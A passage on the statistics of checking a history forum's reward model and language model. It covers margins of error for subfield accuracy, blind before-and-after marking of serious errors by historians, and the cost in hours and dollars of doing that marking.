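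Measuring accuracy by subfield takes more pairs than measuring it overall. If a model gets 80% of 150 pairs on modern history and 40% of 50 pairs on medieval history, its total is still 70%. The medieval figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the model could be slightly better than guessing there or much worse. Either way, the forum shouldn't use the model as a reward for medieval questions until historians have labelled more pairs. In the meantime, it could send those answers to a verifier or a specialist.

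For the final check, historians mark serious errors in the language model's answers from before and after training, without knowing which are which. Suppose 20% of answers had a serious error before training and 30% do afterwards. With 100 answers from each version, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so the forum could easily miss the decline. With 300 from each, it is about 7 points. At 10 minutes an answer, marking all 600 would take 100 hours, or $6,000 at $60 an hour. As with any factuality score, the historians should also record the number of claims and refusals. They should have space for comments too, because a remark that the answers have started to feel wrong may be the first sign of a problem that none of the scores measure.
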